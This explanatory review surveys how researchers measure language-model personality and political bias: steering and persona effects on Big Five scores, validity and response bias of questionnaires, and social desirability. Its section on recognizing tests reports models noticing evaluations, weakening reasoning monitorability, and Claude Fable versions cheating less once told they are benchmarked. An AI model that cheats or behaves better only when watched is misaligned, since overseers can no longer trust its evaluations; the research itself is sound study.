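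The score also depends on the grader's standard for even-handedness. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main grader, agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the pairs they both graded, compared with 85% agreement among people in a similar test. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one reply sounded neutral but avoided the request, whereas Claude rated it as uneven. This difference affected Llama 4's score the most.

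Anthropic has since used the same evaluation to compare successive models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that even-handedness without a system prompt rose from 94.9% for Mythos 5 to 98.3% for Mythos 5.1, or roughly 46 more even-handed pairs out of 1,350. The gain came mainly from humorous stories and requests to persuade the user. A drop in refusals from 5.1% to 2.1% may have contributed, since refusing only one side makes a pair uneven.

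In October 2026, Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for its Claude 5.5 models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot. With a score this high, the evaluation can hardly detect further improvement, but it could still detect an intervention that made a model less even-handed.

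Researchers can avoid relying on a grading model by having people judge the answers. In a study described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, users overwhelmingly perceived some popular models as leaning left, and a small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral. Such judgments measure how users see the answers, which matters for trust, but they may also reflect the users' own politics.

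A test based on realistic writing can still place a model politically. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of about 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish political issues. The researchers classified each text as for, against or neutral and compared the results with the positions of Swedish parties. Most models were near the middle, but Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. A position relative to parties is easier to interpret than a political compass coordinate, though it applies only to one country's parties at one election.

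A before-and-after comparison can also use realistic requests. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 American users asked ChatGPT the same election questions twice with its memory of their past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated each answer's slant on a seven-point scale. The difference between the two answers without memory provided the noise floor, which is how much ratings vary when the memory setting stays the same.

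In this preliminary analysis, an answer with memory differed from one without memory by about 0.1 points more than two answers without memory differed from each other. On average, memory moved the answers slightly toward the user's party. The effect seemed to come from what the answers emphasized. Only 2 of the 576 answers about how to vote contained an outright recommendation, so a test that asked ChatGPT to choose a candidate would probably have missed the effect.

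## What do steering and persona prompts do to the scores?

Activation steering and persona prompts can move most Big Five scores in a chosen direction, often by more than a point on a five-point scale. The size of the shift depends on the test, and scores for other traits usually move too. Researchers can compare the same model's answers with and without either intervention.

### Building and adding a trait direction

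In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, the texts for building each trait direction came from the 2022 model-written persona battery. For example, answering "No" to a statement about hating new ideas and art expresses high openness, and answering "Yes" expresses low openness. The direction v at a given layer is the difference in average activations between the two kinds of text:

v = average(high) - average(low)

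While the model generates a reply, the program changes the activations at that layer for every token:

new activations = old activations + β × v / |v|

Here |v| is the length of v. Dividing by it gives every direction a length of 1, so β alone sets the strength. Suppose the activations had only two numbers, which averaged (4, 5) for high-openness texts and (1, 1) for low-openness texts. Then v is (3, 4), its length is 5, and steering with β = 2 adds (1.2, 1.6). A negative β steers the model toward low openness.

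Steering a model too strongly ruins its text. When the researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B toward various emotions, strengths from about 1 to 8 worked if they changed only a few layers. Steering every layer required strengths below 1, and even those made the writing worse. For their main comparisons, they kept only methods whose replies averaged at least 4 out of 5 for fluency. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) reports that steering toward low openness may also make a model refuse to interact, which would leave some questionnaire items unanswered.

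Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, built steering directions from 5,000 high-trait and 5,000 low-trait examples for each Big Five trait. They then interviewed five models with questions from the Big Five Inventory and scored the written answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Trait | Steered down | Not steered | Steered up |
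|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.4 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Extraversion | 1.5 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Agreeableness | 1.3 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Neuroticism | 1.0 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

The gap between the two steered versions averages 2.64 points. Across all five models, 48 of the 50 shifts went in the intended direction. One exception was Ministral-8B's neuroticism, which couldn't fall because it was already at the minimum of 1.0. The other was Qwen-14B's agreeableness, which dropped from 3.9 to 3.7 when the researchers steered it up.

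A trait's original score limits how far it can move. Llama's agreeableness fell by 2.9 points but rose by only 0.3, because instruction training had already left it near the top of the scale. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 53 traits in two models. In one of them, steering raised the score for exaggerated language by 42 points and for impoliteness by 41, while the score for respectfulness fell by almost 2. A small upward shift may therefore mean only that the model already scored high on the trait.

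### The best method depends on the test

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* compares prompting, fine-tuning and steering on three personality measures. The first is the Machine Personality Inventory (MPI), a multiple-choice questionnaire of short self-descriptions adapted from human scales. The second uses situations from TRAIT, but the model replies with a sentence of its own, and GPT-4o rates how strongly that sentence shows the trait. For the third, the model writes personal essays, such as a diary entry, and a classifier trained on human essays estimates personality from the style.

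The most detailed comparison is for extraversion. The researchers set each method to the widest range it could cover without degrading the text. Fine-tuning did well on the MPI but worse on the situations and essays. Steering a few middle layers matched or beat the best prompt on the situations and essays, while steering all the layers made the MPI results worse. Fine-tuning would therefore look much better to a researcher who used only the MPI than to one who read what the models wrote.

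Fine-tuning may have done so well on the MPI because the training data came from the persona battery, which trains a model to accept or reject short statements about itself. Answering the MPI is nearly the same task. This similarity between training and test is also a weakness of Lulla and colleagues' dark triad training.

Few-shot prompts, which add example statements to the instruction, separated introverted from extraverted versions more widely than the other prompts did. But they also pushed the TRAIT scores to the extremes, with nearly every reply in the extraverted version rated 5 out of 5. A model that gives the most outgoing reply in every situation is closer to a caricature than to a real extravert, who might still want a quiet evening now and then.

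The essay results are the weakest evidence of the three because the classifier was right about only 61% of unseen human essays, even with just two options for each trait. The other four traits broadly followed the same pattern as extraversion, with prompts doing best overall.

The same researchers also measured the gap between self-reports and writing for emotions. They tried to make Llama 3.1 8B express a target emotion, such as anger or joy. They asked the model to pick its current emotion from a list and, separately, had GPT-4o label the emotion in its open-ended replies.

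| Method | Picks the target emotion | Writes with the target emotion | Fluency, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt, high intensity | 100% | 87.3% | 4.6 |
| Fine-tuning on example replies | 46.7% | 73.5% | 4.8 |
| Steering layers 16 and 17, strength 5 | 98.6% | 74.5% | 4.3 |
| Steering all layers, strength 0.55 | 1.7% | 72.7% | 4.5 |

The last three methods changed the writing by almost the same amount, yet their self-report results range from 2% to 99%. When all layers were steered, the model expressed the target emotion in most replies but almost never chose it from the list. Steering any one of several layers from 8 to 17 changed the writing, but only steering layer 16 or 17 also changed the self-reports.

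The two steering methods used directions derived from different texts, so the layers may not explain the whole difference. The results also may not apply to trait questionnaires, because emotions are passing states and a questionnaire has many more items than a single choice from a list. Still, the table shows that a self-report can miss a large change in how a model writes. In the extraversion tests, by contrast, fine-tuning produced a large shift on the inventory and a smaller one in the writing.

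### A character description can cancel the steering

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, built their directions without contrasting pairs. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano and Hermione Granger, and explain each answer. This gave every character five trait scores and a written description. The model then answered general questions while playing each character, and the researchers used linear regression to find the direction in its activations that best predicted each trait score:

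trait score = w · activations + b + error

The weights w form the direction. Regression uses the whole range of scores, so moderately outgoing characters also contribute, whereas comparing high and low examples treats the trait as either present or absent.

To test steering, Frising and Balcells gave the model ten statements, five extraverted and five introverted, and asked it to choose the five that fit it best. As they raised the steering strength from -0.4 to 0.4, the choices moved from introverted to extraverted. The choices changed in steps at uneven intervals, so some increases in strength didn't change the answers. Half of the statements came from the questionnaire used to find the steering directions, which makes this a fairly easy test.

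They then added a description of an extraverted character to the prompt, and the steering stopped having any visible effect. The model kept choosing extraverted statements even when steered toward introversion at the strongest setting. A ceiling effect can't explain this, because the choices had plenty of room to move in that direction.

The result matters for before-and-after comparisons because many deployed models have a system prompt that describes a character. A questionnaire given without that prompt could show a large shift that disappears in use, or a prompt added for the test could hide a real shift. But the steering here was fairly weak. Frising and Balcells changed the activations only at the last token of the input, while the description took up many tokens that the model could keep using as it answered. Steering every token might have had more effect. The paper's main forced-choice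 results also cover only extraversion.

Open-ended replies barely changed under steering, even without a character description. Frising and Balcells judged this by reading examples, not scoring them, so they may have missed subtle effects. How they built the directions also mattered. Directions from the last token of the prompt distinguished outgoing adjectives from reserved ones well but did not steer the model reliably.

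### Other traits move too

Many steering studies score only the trait they set out to change. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) says that other traits will probably shift too, but leaves measuring them to later work. Bhandari and colleagues also report questionnaire results only for the steered trait, although their analysis of the directions gives a reason to expect other traits to change.

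They used principal component analysis to look for a few underlying directions that account for most of the differences among the five trait directions. In the four models they report, three components explained 93% to 96% of the variance. This suggests that the traits share much of their representation, so steering one could easily affect another. But the figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method normally subtracts the average first, which leaves at most four components for five directions. Three components would then explain 75% of the variance even if the five directions were equally long and at right angles to one another.

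Frising and Balcells found much less overlap, with directions for different traits nearly at right angles. Their method may have contributed to this. They averaged the activations of all characters with the same trait score, and ten items scored from 1 to 5 allow only 41 possible totals, so each regression had at most 41 data points to fit thousands of weights. The resulting directions could be partly noise, and random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles.

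Persona prompts give more direct evidence, because researchers have scored several traits under each one. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) gave five models prompts that described a character with a string of adjectives. For example, the prompt for low conscientiousness includes "extremely messy", "extremely irresponsible" and "extremely lazy". Other prompts asked for a high or medium level of one trait. The models answered the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the SD3 under each prompt.

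The table shows GPT-4.1's scores, calculated by adding the reported changes to its scores without a persona.

| Prompt | Score on the prompted trait | Narcissism | Machiavellianism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.11 | 2.56 | 1.33 |
| Low agreeableness | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.56 |
| High extraversion | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1.89 | 2.89 |
| High neuroticism | 4.87 | 2.44 | 2.78 | 3.22 |
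| Low conscientiousness | 1.10 | 3.00 | 2.22 | 1.78 |
| Medium agreeableness | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Low agreeableness raised all three dark triad traits to or near the top of the scale. People who score low on agreeableness also tend to score higher on these traits, so the model exaggerated a human pattern. High extraversion raised narcissism to the maximum but lowered Machiavellianism, whereas a general tendency to agree would have raised both.

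Prompting for one Big Five trait also changed the scores on other traits. When prompted for low extraversion, GPT-4.1 scored 2.2 points lower on openness, 1.4 lower on conscientiousness and 1.5 higher on neuroticism. These changes are larger than many of the shifts that researchers have reported after fine-tuning. In a study that scored only extraversion, the same prompt would appear to change only that trait.

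Results from the medium prompt suggest caution in interpreting such spillover. Under this prompt, which called for neither high nor low agreeableness, all eight of GPT-4.1's trait scores were 3.00, the midpoint of the scale, most likely because it answered 3 to almost everything. Its psychopathy score had started at 1.33, so this looks like a rise of 1.67 points, to well above the human average. DeepSeek-V3 had started at 2.78, so the same prompt raised its psychopathy score by only 0.22. The apparent change in character depended on how far each model's score had been from the midpoint.

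The prompts also changed scores on safety and knowledge tests. Fitz and colleagues report that prompting for low conscientiousness lowered three of the models' scores by 20 to 40 percentage points on safety tests, which include multiple-choice questions about ethics and common misconceptions. Under the same prompt, GPT-4.1's psychopathy score rose by only 0.45, and its scores on the other two dark traits fell. A researcher using only the SD3 to look for a loss of safety would have seen little cause for concern, even though the model's conscientiousness score fell by almost three points.

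Such a drop may reflect careless answers rather than weaker ethics, since the prompt describes a careless, negligent character. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell too. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In a check with varied versions of the prompt, the difference in MMLU scores between high and low conscientiousness was 14.6 points according to the appendix text but 4.0 according to the accompanying table.

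A prompt combining low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism gives better evidence of a specific effect. It lowered GPT-4.1's score on everyday moral questions by 26.4 points but its MMLU score by less than 3. It also raised the psychopathy score to 4.89. It is unclear why the MMLU score barely fell here, since the prompt included low conscientiousness.

Some side effects are harder to guess from the trait's name. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* reports that steering a model toward agreeableness made it agree with stereotypes more often, and that fine-tuning a model to be neurotic made it easier to trick into unsafe replies. Either effect would be hard to predict from a questionnaire score.

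### Side effects in ordinary replies

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) looked for a much wider range of side effects. They rated 67 behaviors in model-generated text, such as thoroughness, empathy, taking the initiative and detecting harmful intent. They did not use a questionnaire, so the study shows how steering changes a model's replies but not its self-descriptions.

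They steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B toward and away from one behavior at a time, using 96 prompts that ranged from coding problems to emotional complaints. For each prompt, they generated four replies at each of five strengths, and a judge model scored every reply on all 67 behaviors, nearly always from 1 to 4. They then fitted a straight line through the scores to see how fast each behavior changed with strength:

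side effect = average slope × width of the strength range

If a behavior's score rises by 4 points per unit of strength and the usable range runs from -0.05 to 0.05, the side effect is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 points. Some directions did not reliably change even their target behavior, so the researchers analyzed the side effects of only 47 to 52 directions in each model.

Depending on the model, 33% to 50% of the tested pairs had a statistically significant side effect. Steering one behavior typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the largest in Gemma-3-4B were over one point. For example, that model's initiative score rose by 1.09 points when it was steered toward explaining policies clearly.

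Steering in random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength. This suggests that the side effects come from the particular directions and not from disturbing the model in general, but the control covered only six combinations and one random seed. When the prompts were split in half, the two halves ranked the side effects similarly, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, which is stronger evidence that the effects are real.

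The effects were often asymmetric. Steering Gemma-3-4B to be more thorough made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. In 18% to 26% of the pairs where each behavior significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs.

Measuring the overlap between two trait directions is a poor substitute for scoring both traits. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of overlap, is the same whichever behavior is steered, so it can't predict that steering the first will raise the second while steering the second will lower the first. Even the best version of this measure explained no more than 23% of the variation in side effects. Ong and colleagues also cite *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026), in which setting trait directions at right angles did not stop them from interfering.

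A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in the 67 side effects. At one end, replies were longer, with more explanation, examples and initiative, and at the other they were brief and punchy. Reply length alone explained at most 19% of the variation, so the content must have changed as well.

These results depend on the judge. A second judge model ranked the replies similarly (correlation 0.93), but a human rater agreed with the judge less consistently. One of the researchers rated examples of 15 important behaviors by correcting a language model's draft ratings, without seeing the judge's scores. These ratings met the researchers' standard for agreement with the judge on only four of the behaviors.

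A trait inventory might have caught some of these side effects. The questionnaire that Frising and Balcells used includes "I pay attention to details", which is close to thoroughness, and "I sympathize with others' feelings", which is close to empathy. It also includes "I don't talk a lot", so a model steered toward short answers might score lower on extraversion. That score would mislabel a real change, because a model that writes briefly hasn't necessarily become less sociable. Other behaviors, such as disclosing uncertainty, giving examples and making code more secure, have no close match in the Big Five.

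The typical side effect might also be too small to notice. Ong and colleagues measure the change from the strongest steering away from a behavior to the strongest steering toward it, so the change from the unsteered model is only about half as large, at 0.10 to 0.13 points. The equivalent shift on a five-point scale would be 0.13 to 0.17 points, even if the model's self-description changed as much as its replies. Reordering the questions can move a nine-item trait score by about as much. A short questionnaire given once would probably catch only the largest side effects, and only those its items cover.

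## Do the scales measure the same traits in models as in people?

Researchers disagree about whether personality questionnaires measure the same traits in models as in people. If they don't, a higher agreeableness score after fine-tuning or steering may not mean that the model has become more agreeable. When models play many different characters, their scores can pass the usual tests of validity. But when researchers compare many models with one another, the scores don't separate most of the Big Five traits, and they differ mainly because of how each model uses the answer scale.

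### Evidence that the scales work

Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, made the best-known case that personality tests can be valid for models. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published an expanded version in 2025, which covers 18 models. The researchers applied four tests that psychologists use on human questionnaires:

- Reliability here means internal consistency among the items for one trait.
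- Convergent validity means that two questionnaires about the same trait give similar results, so a respondent with a high extraversion score on the IPIP-NEO also has one on the BFI.
- Discriminant validity means that scores for different traits are less closely related, so extraversion on one questionnaire should not predict conscientiousness on the other nearly as well.
- Criterion validity means that scores go with other outcomes that theory links to the trait, such as less aggression in agreeable respondents.

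Convergent, discriminant and criterion validity are evidence of construct validity, which means that a test measures the trait it is named after. Serapio-García and colleagues accepted a model's scores on a trait as valid only if its answers passed every check. The evidence of validity was stronger for larger models and for instruction-tuned models.

All four tests rely on correlations, which require many respondents. The researchers created these respondents by giving each model the questionnaires under many prompts, which included short descriptions of different people. If a prompt describes a shy gardener, a capable model will give introverted answers on both questionnaires because it has learned how shy people describe themselves. The results are therefore good evidence that a questionnaire can measure the character a persona prompt describes, but much weaker evidence about a fine-tuned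 model that has no such prompt.

Models may also have seen the questionnaires in training. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2026) reports strong signs of this in 21 models for popular questionnaires, including the BFI-44 and the PVQ-40. The models had memorized items and could adjust their answers to reach a requested score. A model that has learned which items measure extraversion can give matching extraversion scores on two questionnaires without having any lasting tendency to be outgoing.

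More recent support comes from *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), which reports coherent and relatively stable profiles, with personality traits steadier than symptoms of psychological disorders. The study did not compare the profiles with outside measures of behavior, and it acknowledges that they may only reflect common patterns in language. A stable answering habit would also produce a stable profile, even without an underlying trait.

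### Do the five traits separate?

The Big Five come from patterns in how people answer questionnaires. People who call themselves talkative usually also say they enjoy parties, but they are about as likely as anyone else to call themselves tidy. Researchers use factor analysis to find a few underlying dimensions, called factors, that can explain such correlations. The table shows invented correlations between four items in two groups.

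| Pair of items | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| "I am talkative" and "I enjoy parties" | .60 | .60 |
| "I am tidy" and "I plan ahead" | .60 | .60 |
| "I am talkative" and "I am tidy" | .05 | .58 |
| "I enjoy parties" and "I plan ahead" | .05 | .58 |

It takes two factors, extraversion and conscientiousness, to explain the variation in group A's answers, but one factor explains nearly all of it in group B. A researcher could still calculate separate extraversion and conscientiousness scores for group B, but the two scores would contain almost the same information.

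Language models look more like group B. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Four of the five factors merged into one, with correlations of at least .92, so any two of them shared at least about 85% of their variance. They also compared base models with their instruct versions and found that training moved scores toward socially desirable traits. The merged factor could therefore be a general tendency to give socially desirable answers, which would also fit Han and colleagues' finding that more traits were linked with self-regulation after instruction training.

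Unsuitable items probably don't fully explain why the human structure failed to appear in the models, because Zierahn and colleagues had chosen the best of five questionnaires. Before testing the models, they assessed each questionnaire's content validity, meaning how well its items represent the trait when the respondent is a language model. The original human items were not good enough, but items adapted for language models could be.

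Differences between models made up only 3% of the variance in scores, so ranking models by these scores means little. The questionnaire could still detect a change within one model, since the figure would also be low if the models simply had similar traits. Steering has moved some models' trait scores by more than two points, far more than one would expect from differences between ordinary chat models.

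The merged factor matters more for before-and-after comparisons. If openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness all rise after training, the increases may reflect a single change, such as a stronger preference for attractive answers, rather than four separate trait shifts.

In *LLMs Aren't Human* (2026), Zierahn and colleagues compare models' test responses with six defining characteristics of personality and argue that models fully meet none of them. Their objection applies more to the word "personality" than to the use of the scores, since a tendency could affect users without meeting a psychologist's definition of personality.

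### Differences that come from the answer scale

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) tried to separate traits from answering habits. They gave 56 instruct models the 300-item IPIP-NEO and 24 measures of risk preference, including questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. They compared the models with 20,993 people who had taken the personality questionnaire and 1,507 who had completed the risk measures.

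Their statistical model treats each answer, before any reversal, as a sum:

answer = m + k(θ - m) + b + error

Here m is the midpoint of the scale and θ is the respondent's trait level. The keying k is +1 for an ordinary item and -1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias b is a tendency to choose higher or lower answers regardless of the item's content. Suppose a model has a neuroticism level of 3.5 and a bias of 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. It will average 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4.0 on ordinary items such as "I worry about things", and 3 - 0.5 + 0.5 = 3.0 on reverse-keyed items such as "I keep my cool".

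A researcher can calculate both the trait level and the bias from these averages. Half the difference between them is 0.5, so the trait level is 0.5 above the midpoint, at 3.5. Half their sum is 3.5, which is 0.5 above the midpoint, so the bias is 0.5.

If respondents differ mainly in their traits, those who agree more with the ordinary items should agree less with the reverse-keyed ones. This is what people do. For neuroticism, the correlation between the two averages was -.82 among people. Among models it was +.68, so the models that agreed more with worrying also agreed more with keeping their cool. If ρ is this correlation, the share of the variation that comes from response bias is

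bias share = (1 + ρ) / 2

This gives 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five traits, the share was 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for models. Five of the models chose the same number for every item, but the correlations stayed positive when Meyer and colleagues excluded those models.

More capable models were somewhat less biased. The ten proprietary models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, typically had about as much bias as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but roughly twice as much on openness and extraversion. Among open models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, size made little difference. Meyer and colleagues collected the proprietary models' answers in April and May 2026, so newer models may have less bias.

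The bias can make a poor test look reliable. Cronbach's alpha, the most common measure of internal consistency, has a maximum of 1. For models, it reached 0.85 to 0.96 on scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, which psychologists would normally consider very good. On balanced scales, it fell to about zero or below. Across the 29 measures, the average correlation between items was lower when more of the items were reverse-keyed. This relationship was almost perfect in models (r = -.95) and much weaker in people (r = -.41).

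Response bias also affected the tasks. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that prefers the letter B looks like a risk-taker. So replacing a questionnaire with a task does not remove the bias unless the position of the risky option varies.

The cause of the bias is unclear. A general tendency to agree would push every model the same way, but some models leaned toward high answers and others toward low ones. Random noise doesn't explain it either, because each model's bias was fairly stable within one type of test.

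These results concern differences between models without steering or an assigned persona, so they do not imply that 81% to 90% of a shift after an intervention is bias. If steering strongly changes a trait but does not change the answering habit, nearly all of the shift could come from the trait. A researcher can check this by applying the same calculation to the model before and after the intervention.

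### When the intervention changes the measurement

A test has measurement invariance if respondents with the same trait level give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. In a before-and-after comparison, the groups are the original model and the changed one. If an intervention changes how the model uses the scale, invariance fails, and the score can change even though the trait has not.

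The equation above shows how large this effect can be. After the usual reversal, ordinary items average θ + b and reverse-keyed items average θ - b. If r is the share of reverse-keyed items, then

trait score = θ + (1 - 2r)b

and so

change in score = change in θ + (1 - 2r) × change in b

Suppose fine-tuning leaves all three dark traits unchanged but raises the bias b by 0.45 points. The SD3 reverse-scores a different number of items for each trait, so the results would be as follows.

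| Scale | Reverse-keyed items | Change in trait | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0 of 9 | 0 | +0.45 |
| Psychopathy | 2 of 9 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Narcissism | 3 of 9 | 0 | +0.15 |
| A balanced scale | half | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who looked only at the SD3 scores might wrongly conclude that the model had developed stronger dark traits, especially manipulativeness. The balanced scale would not show this change.

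An intervention could also make a model use the ends of the scale more, and balanced items would not correct for this. Suppose that a model with an agreeableness level of 3.6 originally averages 3.6 on ordinary items and 2.4 on reverse-keyed ones, and that training increases every answer's distance from the midpoint by half. The averages become 3.9 and 2.1, so the model's score rises to 3.9 while the calculated bias stays at zero. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical model leaves out extreme and midpoint responding.

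Fitz and colleagues' prompt for medium agreeableness instead moved all eight of GPT-4.1's trait scores to the midpoint. If all the scores move toward or away from the midpoint by a similar proportion, the model is more likely to have changed how it uses the scale than to have changed in eight separate traits.

### Answers that look good

People often give answers that make them look good, and models do something similar. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha and colleagues (2024) gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, starting a new conversation for each batch. With larger batches, the models described themselves as more extraverted, conscientious and agreeable, and less neurotic. The shift was clear by 20 questions, according to Stanford HAI's interview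 with two of the researchers, *large language models just want to be liked*. Telling a model it was taking a personality test had a similar effect, even with only one question.

A version with only reverse-keyed items showed a smaller shift, so part of the effect may be a preference for high answers. But reverse-keyed items can't remove social desirability bias. A model giving the most socially desirable answers will agree that it sympathizes with others and disagree that it ignores their problems. Both answers raise its agreeableness score, just as a real increase in agreeableness would. Meyer and colleagues' method counts such answers as part of the trait, so the 10% to 19% of variation it attributes to traits may include some social desirability bias.

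*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) tests another remedy, a forced-choice questionnaire. Each item pairs two statements that are similarly attractive but describe different traits, such as being organized and being good company. Neither choice makes the model look better, so the answer should depend more on the traits themselves. The paper compares this questionnaire with ordinary rating scales, measuring socially desirable responding by how far a model's estimated traits move when the instructions change.

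Across nine instruct models, the matched pairs reduced socially desirable answers and still recovered the assigned personality profiles. As in Serapio-García and colleagues' study, this shows that the questionnaire can measure a prompted character. Forced choice also mainly compares traits with one another, so if an intervention strengthened two traits equally, the model's choices between them might not change.

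On questionnaires about prejudice, it is especially easy to tell which answers look good. Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The tests were moderately reliable. The researchers then checked convergent validity (whether the scores were related to one another as theory predicts) and ecological validity (whether the scores matched the models' behavior in realistic tasks).

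The test scores did not match behavior in the tasks, and some correlations between the two were negative. A negative correlation is worse than none for somebody choosing between models, because the model with the less sexist score would tend to behave in a more sexist way. Test questions whose wording reveals the trait may contribute to the mismatch, but the result alone doesn't show what caused it.

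### Recognizing a test

A list of statements to rate from 1 to 5 looks very much like a test, and recent models notice even less obvious tests. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's work. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

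Researchers can look for such remarks in a model's written reasoning, but their absence doesn't prove that the model took the questions at face value. The AISI report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. For example, newer models can solve harder problems without writing out the steps, and they are better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to.

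Knowing what a test measures can affect a model's results more than knowing that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how OpenAI's agents responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed its success rate substantially. Naming the wrong objective had the opposite effect from naming the right one. This is a concern for personality questionnaires because their items make the objective fairly easy to guess. However, the experiment used agent tasks, so the effect may differ in size for self-descriptions.

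Versions of a model can also differ in how sensitive they are to testing. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an environment that tempted models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring behavior reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The line therefore widened the apparent gap between the versions from 23 to 46 percentage points. This was a quick, tentative experiment in a single environment, but it shows how a before-and-after comparison could mix a change in behavior with a change in the response to being tested.

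In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic linked awareness of testing to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

### Can a scale detect change without measuring a human trait?

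A defender of the questionnaires can claim only that they detect changes in a model, without claiming that they measure human traits. If a model normally gives similar answers each time, and its answers differ clearly after an intervention, then something about the model has changed, even if nobody knows what "agreeableness" means for a language model.

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* supports this use. It found stable information in repeated tests that could help tell models apart, although this worked less well across languages than within one. It treats the profiles as response patterns rather than personalities, and refusals as an additional source of information. It describes the construct validity of human questionnaires for AI systems as provisional.

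Even response bias is useful for detecting changes in a model. If fine-tuning makes a model choose higher numbers regardless of the question, a developer may want to investigate, but it would be wrong to call the change a rise in psychopathy. Scores can also shift for harmless reasons, such as training on math problems or movie reviews.

More specialized tests could make a detected shift easier to interpret. Meyer and colleagues cite a method that collects a model's judgments of more than 100,000 words. It separates these judgments into a part shared with other models, a directional bias, and a pattern of responses to particular words that distinguishes the model from others. Researchers could compare this pattern before and after an intervention without deciding which human trait it represents.

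The modest claim gives less support for concluding that a model has not changed. On a scale with no reverse-keyed items, a trait can fall by 0.3 points while response bias rises by 0.3, leaving the score unchanged.

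## Do a model's answers match how it responds to users?

A questionnaire score is most useful if it predicts how a model will treat its users. Some researchers test this by comparing models, checking whether the ones that describe themselves as cautious also write the most cautious replies. Others check whether a single model's replies favor the values it ranked highest. The match is usually weak, though this may be partly because behavior is also hard to measure.

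### Chatbots as their users see them

In an early large test, *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) created 500 chatbots from GPT-4o. Each had a persona prompt with five adjectives from the high or low end of one Big Five trait, such as "extremely kind", and one of five jobs, such as planning a trip or interviewing a job candidate. Each chatbot answered three personality questionnaires. One person then worked through a task with it and rated its personality on the shortest of the three.

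The chatbots described themselves consistently, with an average correlation of 0.85 between questionnaires. Their self-reports matched users' ratings of their traits less well, with a correlation of about 0.58 for agreeableness and below 0.5 for every other trait. The self-reports were also only weakly related to how users rated the interaction.

Some persona prompts changed users' ratings much more than others. In job interviews, users gave the agreeable chatbots an average of 4.20 out of 5 for agreeableness and the disagreeable ones 1.57. When the chatbot was teaching, users rated the conscientious and unconscientious versions almost equally, at 4.20 and 4.17. The unconscientious tutors may have given well-organized lessons anyway, or the conversations may have been too short for users to notice a difference. Each chatbot also had only one rater, and differences between raters would have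 lowered the correlations.

These chatbots had the same persona prompt when they answered the questionnaires and when they talked to users, which should have made their answers and behavior more alike. Self-reports may therefore match behavior even less in models without a persona prompt.

### Stated values and chosen actions

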